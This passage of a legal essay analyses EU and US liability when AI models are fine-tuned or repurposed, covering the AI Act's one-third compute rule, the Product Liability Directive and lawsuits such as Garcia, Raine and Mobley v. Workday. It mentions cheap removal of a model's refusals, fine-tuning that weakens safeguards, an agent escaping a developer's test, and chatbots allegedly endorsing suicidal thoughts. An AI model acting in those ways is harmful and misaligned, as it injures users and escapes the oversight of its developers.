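An opponent of paragraph 12 can argue that the user sets the purpose. On this view, a general assistant, like a spreadsheet, has nothing to do with hiring until somebody gives it job applications. That person also knows the job, the applicants and how carefully anyone will check the results.

The wording of Article 25 gives this argument some support. The article covers general-purpose systems that were not high-risk until someone else changed their purpose. If every broadly useful assistant were high-risk from the start, that provision would rarely apply to general-purpose systems.

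The argument is weaker against a developer that advertises its assistant for comparing CVs. The Act defines a system's purpose by what the provider intends and publishes, so this developer has set the purpose itself. A developer that promises help with any task and never mentions hiring is the difficult case. Paragraph 12 treats the broad promise as including high-risk uses. A court might agree, since "any task" includes ranking applicants, or it might require more specific evidence that the developer intended that use.

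The final guidelines could still change this. The Commission was due to issue them by 2 February 2026, and the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the law firm Arendt. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports in its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version does not seem to have appeared by early December. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could deal with the informal cases more directly.

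### The one-third rule for models

Article 25 covers AI systems. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act does not address who has to comply when somebody fine-tunes a general-purpose model. The Commission addressed this in guidelines in July 2025. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working threshold is a modification that uses one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

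A common estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations, is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives

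C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. A modifier would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Low-rank adaptation takes even less computing than this estimate, because the software doesn't work out adjustments for the frozen weights.

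A modifier that crosses the threshold has fairly light duties. The European Commission limits them to the modification, so the modifier has to document its changes and the new training data, but not the whole model. A modifier that only uses the model internally may be exempt. CERRE notes that this exemption has three conditions: the model is not essential to a product or service for others, its use doesn't affect people's rights, and it poses no systemic risk. An employer that used its modified model to choose staff would probably fail the second condition.

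### Whether compute is a good measure

The main advantage of the one-third rule is legal certainty. A firm that knows how much computing the original training took can work out whether it will become a provider before it starts modifying the model, and a regulator can check the calculation afterwards. A direct test for a "significant" change in capabilities would require experiments, and the firm and the regulator could disagree about the results.

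The rule's high threshold also spares small firms and hobbyists, which is the Commission's stated reason for it. If every small fine-tune on Hugging Face made its creator a provider, thousands of people would need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data for models that hardly anyone downloads.

However, compute is a poor measure of risk. By the House report's estimate, $4,400 was enough to remove most refusals from Zhipu's newest model, and Clarke and colleagues found that the mix of training examples could matter more than the amount of training. Conversely, a modifier that trained a model on 5 trillion tokens of Finnish and Estonian text would cross the threshold in the example above, even though the training might only improve the model's Finnish and Estonian.

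The threshold also rises with the size of the original training run. If the original took ten times as much computing as in the example, a modifier could use 2 × 10²⁵ operations and stay just below the one-third threshold. The Act presumes that a newly trained model poses systemic risk if its training took more than half that amount.

These weaknesses matter less for hiring than they seem to, because the rules for systems depend on purpose. The software firm becomes the provider of the recruiting agent however little computing it used. They are more serious when someone removes a model's safeguards and publishes the weights. That person isn't offering a high-risk system such as a hiring tool, and used far too little computing to count as the provider of a new model.

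The Commission could still act in an extreme case, because its guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, and removing safeguards might count as a significant change in systemic risk. But a publisher who relied on the one-third rule could reasonably complain, since the rule's main benefit is that people can predict the result.

The concern for small firms is also less convincing when the duty is only to document a modification. A short note on what the modifier changed and which data it used would be useful to buyers, because Laufer and colleagues found many derivatives with automatically generated model cards. The Commission could ask for this note even when a modification uses well below one third of the original model's training compute, without burdening modifiers much.

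### When the rules apply

The European Union has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. As a result, nobody will take over a provider's duties under Article 25 before December 2027. The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 to hiring and the other listed uses, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
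|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including modifiers above the one-third threshold |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for hiring and the other listed uses, including Article 25 |
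| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including Article 25 |

The EU said the delay was partly due to missing technical standards. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

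The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 applies directly to a business that repurposes a system. A business that uses a lawful image editor to make the banned pictures breaks the ban, even if the editor's maker installed good safeguards. The maker also breaks the ban if its system predictably produces them and it hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Private individuals are not deployers under the Act, though criminal law may cover what they do.

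Different authorities will supervise the companies in one chain. The EU's AI Office will generally oversee a system if its maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. National authorities will oversee most other systems. In the hiring case, the AI Office would oversee the developer's own chat service and a national authority would oversee the software firm's recruiting agent, so a complaint about both could require two investigations.

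The rules are less clear for general assistants already on the market. High-risk systems from before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could give an assistant from 2026 a hiring purpose in 2028 without changing its design. The more natural reading is that the company would have to comply, because the assistant wasn't high-risk before and had no exemption to keep. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, though, an assistant promoted for every kind of work would have been high-risk all along, and its developer could claim the exemption. The exemption probably wouldn't last long, since developers of chat assistants often replace the underlying model, and a new model could well count as a significant design change.

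## Who pays under European liability law when a repurposed model does harm?

The AI Act imposes duties on some of the companies that repurpose a model, but injured people must seek compensation under liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon let someone injured by defective software claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. A developer will stay liable for defects that its own updates introduce, and a company that substantially changes another company's model can become liable as its manufacturer. But the directive covers only some kinds of harm, which do not include the rejected job applicant's.

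### What the directive covers

The new rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. They apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December.

Januschewsky (2026) recalls in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian blog post, that lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it through a cloud service. According to a recital, providers of AI systems under the AI Act should count as manufacturers. The directive doesn't mention models separately, but a model inside a product would be a component, since a component can be any tangible or intangible item.

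The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't cover a wrong drug dose in an e-book. A chatbot's developer could argue that a wrong dose in a chat is also information. The better reading seems to be that the chatbot is software, which is a product, and that it generated the dose by running, but courts will have to settle this.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for these kinds of damage:

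- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss don't by themselves trigger liability under the directive, so the applicant whom the recruiting agent ranked sixty-first has no claim under it, however defective the agent was. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point out that many of the harms associated with generative AI fall outside the directive for the same reason.

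### Defects and foreseeable use

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, whether it can keep learning after release, which other products people will connect to it, and its reasonably foreseeable use.

Foreseeable use includes the use that the maker describes, ordinary use given the product's design, and any use that could result from lawful and readily predictable human behaviour. It also includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A provider's own documents largely determine a system's intended purpose under the AI Act, but under the directive a maker can't narrow the foreseeable uses just by writing a shorter list. A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe under the directive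 either.

Makers get some protection in return. Releasing a better version of a product doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a developer can improve a model without admitting fault in the old one.

### Help with proving a claim

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Someone who has only a saved chat would often be unable to do this, so the directive helps in two ways.

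Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order may require the company to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form, but the court must keep it proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective.

Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned. A product that lacks legally required logging, for example, breaks such a rule. Once a defect is established, courts presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

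Another presumption, which could matter most for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. If an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that a model's faulty answer caused an injury, the claimant would probably lose under a national standard that requires a high degree of probability. With the presumption, the claimant could win unless the company rebutted it.

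### A hosted model that its developer updates

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer releases a chat assistant that correctly answers questions about children's medicines. In June, an update meant to shorten its answers makes it leave out the maximum daily dose. A parent gives a child too much, and the child suffers liver damage.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it placed the product on the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The good test results from January would therefore not protect the developer. The parent's mistake wouldn't reduce what the developer owed the child, because under the directive the acts of third parties don't reduce a manufacturer's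 liability.

The developer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the developer's control, not on what the developer knew. Since 2023, researchers have published evidence of unexpected side effects from retraining, so it would be hard to argue that the general danger was unknown. According to a recital, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

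If a pharmacy had built the model into its own app, the child could claim the full amount from the pharmacy, or from the developer if the model had made the app defective. No contract between the two companies could limit that claim. Whichever company paid could then try to recover from the other under national law, though a small software supplier can protect itself by having its business customer waive that right.

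Assistants released before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules at first. But a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification comes from a software update or continuous learning. Many older services could therefore come under the new rules the next time their developers replace the model.

### A fine-tuned open-weight model

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and a start-up fine-tunes them on repair manuals and sells the result as a home-repair assistant. The original model nearly always told people to switch off the power before opening a fuse box. The fine-tuned model often leaves this out, and a customer gets a severe electric shock.

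The start-up is liable as a manufacturer because it developed the assistant and sells it under its own name. It doesn't matter whether its fine-tuning was substantial. The rule on substantial modification extends this liability to someone who changes a finished product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others.

A modifier in that position can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part that its modification didn't affect. This defence works for a refurbished electric bicycle with a new motor and faulty old brakes, but it works poorly for a fine-tuned model, because even a small adapter can change answers on subjects that weren't in the new data.

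Hacker and Holweg suggest a practical alternative: giving the original and modified models the same tests. If only the modified model produces the harmful answer, the modifier would be liable. If the original also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original's provider would be liable. If the provider and the modifier both contributed, both could be liable.

The trouble is that statistical significance depends on the size of the test. Suppose the original leaves out the warning in 1 of every 1,000 answers and the fine-tuned model in 300. The chance that the original makes no mistakes in 100 answers is

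0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%,

so a short test would probably clear it. A test of 10,000 answers would almost certainly find the fault. The two rates are more informative, since they suggest that 299 of every 300 omissions would not have happened without the fine-tuning.

The comparison also requires a copy of the original model, which may be hard to get if the developer hosted the model and has since retired it. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of reference models. If a developer doesn't deposit a copy, they want the law to presume fault or a defect unless the developer proves otherwise.

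Whether the company that published the weights is liable depends partly on why it published them. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university had published the model for research, the customer could claim only from the start-up. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid cloud service would have a weaker case for the exemption. A company whose licence forbids certain uses would also have a weaker case, because the directive describes free software as something people can freely use and modify.

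If the directive is read literally, the publisher could also be liable for defects that a stranger added. A modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open licence expressly permits modifications. Under a recital, making integration technically possible, or not prohibiting it, isn't consent, but a written licence goes further than either. A more sensible reading would require the publisher to have approved the particular change, since it can't inspect or stop what strangers do with the weights. Consent would be much easier to find if the start-up had fine-tuned the model through the developer's own service.

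### An unmodified model used for an excluded purpose

In the third case, it is 2028 and the haulage company uses a general office assistant to assign shifts to its drivers, although the developer's terms exclude managing workers. The assistant gives one driver several night shifts with too little rest between them. The dispatcher approves the rota without checking it, and the driver falls asleep and injures a cyclist.

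The exclusion wouldn't necessarily protect the developer, because planning shifts is a lawful and predictable use of an office assistant and the cyclist never agreed to the terms. But the cyclist would have to show that the public is entitled to expect such an assistant to plan shifts within lorry drivers' rest limits, and a court might decide that the public expects a dispatcher to check them. The claim would be stronger if the developer had advertised the assistant for scheduling, and weaker if the assistant had refused or had displayed an instruction to check the rest periods.

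The haulage company probably isn't a manufacturer, because it didn't change the software. The directive's definition of a substantial modification mentions a change of purpose, but only as the effect of "a modification of a product". The cyclist could argue that the company became the assistant's provider under the AI Act by giving it a high-risk purpose, and that the directive's recital treats such providers as manufacturers. But the cyclist may not need this argument, because ordinary national law would probably hold the company responsible for sending out an exhausted driver.

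### Should a new provider also be a new manufacturer?

Hacker and Holweg think whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act by modifying a model should also become its new manufacturer under the directive. The directive takes its definition of "substantial modification" from EU product safety law where that law has one. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is the most specific such law for AI, so its definition should apply.

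They would also change who counts as a provider. A modifier would first check whether it had crossed the Commission's one-third compute threshold, then look for major new risks, considering how severe, likely and easy to detect each harm is. Crossing the threshold or finding a major risk would normally make the modifier a provider. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data usually wouldn't, but a small run on heavily biased data would. Letting a model search an ordinary company archive wouldn't, though letting it search a nuclear regulator's files might.

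The second check would catch dangerous changes that take little computing. The match between the roles is less neat than the proposal suggests, however.

| Case | New provider under the AI Act? | Manufacturer under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| A firm removes a model's refusals with little compute and sells it | Not under the one-third rule; yes under Hacker and Holweg's test | Probably |
| A firm puts its name on an ordinary chat assistant | No, unless the assistant is high-risk | Yes |
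| An employer gives an unmodified assistant a high-risk purpose | Possibly | Probably not |
| A firm uses half the original compute to improve a model's Finnish, without adding risk | Yes, for the model | Not because of the modification alone |

The legal argument also has a gap. The AI Act's definition compares a change with the system's first conformity assessment, which most general-purpose models never had. Where product safety law sets no threshold, the directive applies its own test, which has no compute threshold. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard or change the nature or level of an existing one.

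A shared definition would let companies use the same records for regulators and courts. But courts shouldn't treat provider status as the only way to become a manufacturer. If they did, and the Commission kept its one-third rule, a modifier whose small training run led to an injury could avoid both a provider's duties and a manufacturer's liability.

One reason to set a lower threshold for liability than for a provider's duties is that the duties cost every modifier money in advance, while liability costs money mainly when a defective product hurts someone. Hacker and Holweg partly allow for this by proposing lighter regulatory duties for modifiers and small firms while leaving their liability unchanged. Hacker and Holweg's risk check can also miss problems hidden in training data that looks harmless.

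### How far countries have implemented the rules

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and many will be late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, found in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken early steps and five had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which the government published on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

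A directive doesn't directly create duties for private companies, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline for putting it into national law may have to rely on the old law. Courts there must still interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national versions also differ. Finland lets claimants recover even when nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have proposed dropping the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which would make that presumption easier to use. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this change and expect claimants to choose the most favourable country where they can.

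### What is left to national fault law

Each country's own law still governs harms outside the directive and most claims against companies that merely use a system. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. A claimant in a negligence case therefore usually has to prove fault without the new presumptions. Hacker and Holweg think this will sometimes be impossible when several companies contributed to a system.

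The rejected applicant might have a stronger claim under discrimination law, which doesn't require proof of fault. They would have to link the penalty for career gaps to a protected characteristic, for instance by showing that it mainly affected women. On Hacker and Holweg's reading, the software firm and the haulage company could then both be liable, but the developer would be liable only if its original model showed the same or very similar bias.

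Without such a connection, the applicant would need another basis for a claim. German and Dutch law, among others, allow damages for breach of a statute that protects individuals, and Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is such a statute. But its duties for hiring systems don't begin until December 2027, so they can't be breached before then.

The new directive also doesn't cover software that a company never placed on the market or put into service. If an agent escapes from a developer's test and damages someone's computer, as could have happened in the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim would probably have to rely on national law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, and one Green member wanted them to cover testing and development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*,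 reports that centre-right members opposed this, and that one argued the AI Act is already a full rulebook.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

German courts have been extending existing law to AI output. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two local publishers to scams after confusing them with other companies.

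In a similar case in 2013, Germany's highest civil court required Google to act on defamatory autocomplete suggestions once it knew about them. The Munich court went further. According to Vetrugno in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, it reasoned that a summary makes new statements that appear in none of the linked pages, so Google is responsible for them as its own content, even before anyone complains. The court also rejected the argument that users should check the summaries themselves.

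The security writer Schneier (2026) supports this approach in *AI and Liability*, arguing that companies should answer for their AI agents as they do for human staff. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year. That is probably too high, because it assumes every search produces a summary. Even if the true number is much lower, Google could face many claims, though most errors harm nobody.

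The ruling helps people whose reputations AI output has damaged, a harm that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. Its immediate effect is limited because it granted a temporary injunction rather than compensation, and Google was preparing to appeal. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted, at least in principle, similar liability under other laws. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

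The Munich case was also simpler than most cases of repurposing, because Google both built the system and showed its output to the public. If a travel company put a rented model on its website and the output defamed a hotel, some of the court's reasons would apply to the travel company and others to the developer. The travel company would have introduced the system and presented the answer as its own, but the developer would control the model that produced it.

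## Who pays under United States law?

An American court hearing a case like the travel company's would mostly apply state tort law, because it has no product liability directive. Tort law is the largely judge-made set of rules on compensation for injuries. It developed around cars, machines and medicines, and it differs from state to state. In recent years judges have allowed claims to proceed against the company behind a chatbot app, the company that supplied its technology, and a vendor of hiring software, without deciding whether the companies were liable. No American court appears to have reached a final judgment on who pays when somebody repurposes a model.

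### Design defects in software

As in Europe, a claimant who relies on strict product liability must show that the product was defective. A design defect is a fault in the plan for a product, so every copy has it. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Others weigh its risks against its benefits, and often require the claimant to show that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. A safer design for a chatbot might include an age check, or a rule that stops role-play and offers a crisis line when a user mentions suicide.

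Judges disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had become attached to a character modelled on one from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

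Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is stronger for a tendency to agree with a suicidal user, which is hard to separate from the characters' words, than for a missing age check, which is a fault whatever the characters say.

Claimants usually plead negligence as well. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. Judge Learned Hand's well-known formula for carelessness says that a company should take a precaution if

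B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the chance of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter for suicidal messages costs a counselling app $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a death from 2% to 1%. If a court values the loss at $5 million, the filter saves an expected $50,000 a year, so leaving it out would be negligent. Courts rarely have such figures, and for a new use of a model there may be no record from which to estimate P.

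A firm that builds a counselling app around a rented model designs the app, so it would be responsible for a missing filter. If it also fine-tunes the model, its choice of training data becomes part of the design. Whether the model's original developer must also pay depends mainly on the rules for component parts and later alterations.

### A model as a component

Someone who sells ordinary bolts isn't liable just because a customer used them to build an unsafe ladder. Under the usual American rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into the finished product in a way that made the product defective.

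The mother in *Garcia* also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* reports that Google argued the complaint didn't identify any Google part inside the app. The judge let the claim proceed because the complaint alleged that Google had contributed technology, given the start-up access to its cloud infrastructure and helped integrate its models. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's reference to a "considerable level of involvement". Google denied having created or managed any part of the app.

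Goldman worries that any company supplying a model for someone else's product could now be strictly liable for whatever that product does. Model makers might respond by selling only their own apps, which would concentrate the market further. Goldman's reading seems broader than the ruling, since the judge relied on an unusually close relationship. A developer that rents out a model through an API on standard terms participates much less in designing its customers' products. One that sends engineers to adapt the model for a counselling app, or fine-tunes it for the customer, is closer to Google's alleged role.

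If a stranger downloads a developer's weights and fine-tunes them, the developer has taken no part in the integration. The claimant would then have to prove that the original model was defective, perhaps with the side-by-side tests that Hacker and Holweg suggest.

The component-parts rule is harder to apply when agents call other agents. Anita Srinivasan, in a post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, points out that the rule assumes somebody chose the parts in advance. If one company's running agent picks another company's agent, no person has chosen that combination. The claimant may also be unable to find out what instructions passed between the agents, so Srinivasan wants the law to require a record of every handover.

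Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and several similar cases. The 2025 ruling was therefore never tested on appeal or at trial, and other courts don't have to follow it. Character Technologies still faces claims from governments. Frances and Pierre (2026) report that Kentucky sued it in early 2026 over allegedly unfair and deceptive practices.

### Alterations by a later party

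In many states, strict liability covers a product only if it reaches the user without substantial change. New York's highest court applied this rule in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), after a factory owner had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine and a worker's hand went through it. The court held that the machine's maker was not liable for a design defect, because the machine had been safe when it was sold. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that the maker of a meat grinder could still be liable for failing to warn people about using it without its guard.

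California law is stricter with manufacturers and relieves them of liability because of a later change to the product only if the change was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

Removing the refusals from a downloaded model is much like cutting a hole in a safety gate. In New York, the developer would have a good defence to a claim that the design was defective, but might still need to show that it had warned users. In California, the developer would have to argue that the alteration was unforeseeable, which is difficult when making it costs only a few thousand dollars. In either state, whoever altered the model and sold it would generally be liable as a manufacturer.

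Ordinary fine-tuning fits the machine cases less well. Since Qi and colleagues' experiments in 2023, developers have known that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. If oiling a machine made its safety gate fall off, a court might well blame the designer. A claimant could likewise blame a developer that sells fine-tuning as a routine service and doesn't test the results.

A scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer would find it harder to argue that someone had altered its model. The developer could still argue that the product that caused the injury was the agent, which another company designed.

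### Foreseeable misuse and the ChatGPT cases

Manufacturers also have to design for misuse they can reasonably foresee. A chair maker, for example, should expect people to stand on chairs. Misuse that nobody could have expected can defeat a claim, and in many states even foreseeable misuse reduces the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

This rule matters in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in August 2025. They allege that their son first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided his suicidal thoughts to it. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI answered that misuse and unforeseeable use had contributed to their son's death, and pointed to its terms, which require parental consent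 for minors and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

Terms of service seem a weak basis for calling this use unforeseeable. Teenagers often break such terms, and developers' own usage records show people bringing personal troubles to chatbots. Not collecting such records would be a poor legal strategy for a developer, since courts ask what a company should have known as well as what it knew.

In February 2026, the Superior Court in San Francisco brought *Raine* and similar suits before one court (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The National Law Review counts twelve cases in the original group. Their complaints allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without enough safety testing. One suit against OpenAI, *Shamblin*, concerns a 23-year-old who died by suicide. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports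 that the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's upgrade to the model GPT-4o. If they prove this, the harm would come from a change OpenAI made to a product the user already had.

More private suits followed in October 2026, and their lawyers expected them to join the coordinated proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The court had not yet decided whether OpenAI was liable. A federal judge is hearing a related murder-suicide case separately and refused in April to pause it. The claims in that case include strict liability and negligence, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

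In another suit, reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Foreseeability should be easy to show, since so many people ask chatbots about their health. Showing that he would have gone to hospital in time without ChatGPT will probably be harder.

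Violent crimes raise harder questions about foreseeability. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped plan the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked the First Amendment. A company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some of them will commit violent crimes, but not which ones.

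State governments have sued too. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 on counts including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, and Bernard and Hendrix describe their main charge as false claims about safety. A state can prove such a charge without showing which company's software injured a particular person, so changes by later parties matter less. However, civil penalties usually go to the government rather than to the people who were hurt.

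### Warnings after sale

A seller may have to warn customers about a danger that it discovers after the sale. States differ on this, but under a widely used formulation, the duty arises if a reasonable seller would give a warning because

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk
- it can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know about the risk
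- it can communicate the warning effectively, and they can act on it
- the risk is serious enough to justify the effort.

Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous advice to suicidal users once somebody adds a memory feature. It has contact details for every API customer, so it could email the counselling app's maker within a day. But it can't identify everyone who downloaded the weights, let alone those who received a renamed copy. A court would probably expect a prominent notice on the download page, and might expect nothing more. A firm that built its product on the downloaded model would have to warn its own customers once it learned of the problem.

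A duty to warn rarely includes a duty to recall the product. But a developer that hosts a model can repair or withdraw it for everyone at once, so a claimant could argue that it was negligent to keep the model running after learning of a serious danger. Older cases give little guidance on this argument because a car maker, for example, could not replace the brakes on every car at once.

The duty to warn customers about a product is separate from any duty to report a customer to the police. In April 2026, the law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed seven federal suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people. The complaints allege that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. American law doesn't normally require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime, though many states make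 an exception when a psychotherapist's patient threatens an identifiable victim. The families' claims may depend on whether courts extend a similar duty to chatbot companies. Such a duty could lead companies to report too many innocent users, or to monitor less so that they know less.

A San Francisco judge intervened in a case where the threatened person was identifiable. In April 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account blocked and hand over his chat logs, after his former partner said he was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim for negligent entrustment, the rule used against people who lend a car to an obviously dangerous driver. That rule suits a hosted model because the company can withdraw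 access, but it is poorly suited to weights that somebody has already downloaded.

### A hiring vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* is the case closest to the haulage company's. Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says its tools screened him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

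Federal discrimination law mainly binds employers, but it also covers their agents. Workday wasn't Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to it, since its tools allegedly rejected some candidates and recommended others. She contrasted this with an employer sorting candidates itself in a spreadsheet.

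On that reasoning, the software firm's liability could depend on how the haulage company's recruiter used the ranking. While the recruiter read every application, the software was closer to a spreadsheet. Once the recruiter opened only the top twenty, the software was in effect rejecting people, and the firm began to look like an agent even though it had changed nothing. The developer of the underlying chat model would be harder to hold liable, since no employer had delegated hiring to it. As in Europe, the rejected applicant would also have to link the penalty for career gaps to a protected characteristic.

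In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed an age-discrimination claim to go forward as a collective action, in which people with similar claims sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026.

Workday is now trying to break up the group suing it. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from 10 November 2026, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the tools, that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and that the court would have to decide separately for every job whether Workday acted as an agent. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

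Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had enabled one of the disputed features (112 had and nearly 500 hadn't). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a hundred people apply for each job, 99 of them are rejected or hear nothing with or without the software. The useful comparison is between the rejection rates of older and younger applicants, but Workday says the data from the case contain no ages. Its argument about configuration is better, because the same tool could reject people at one company and only sort files at another.

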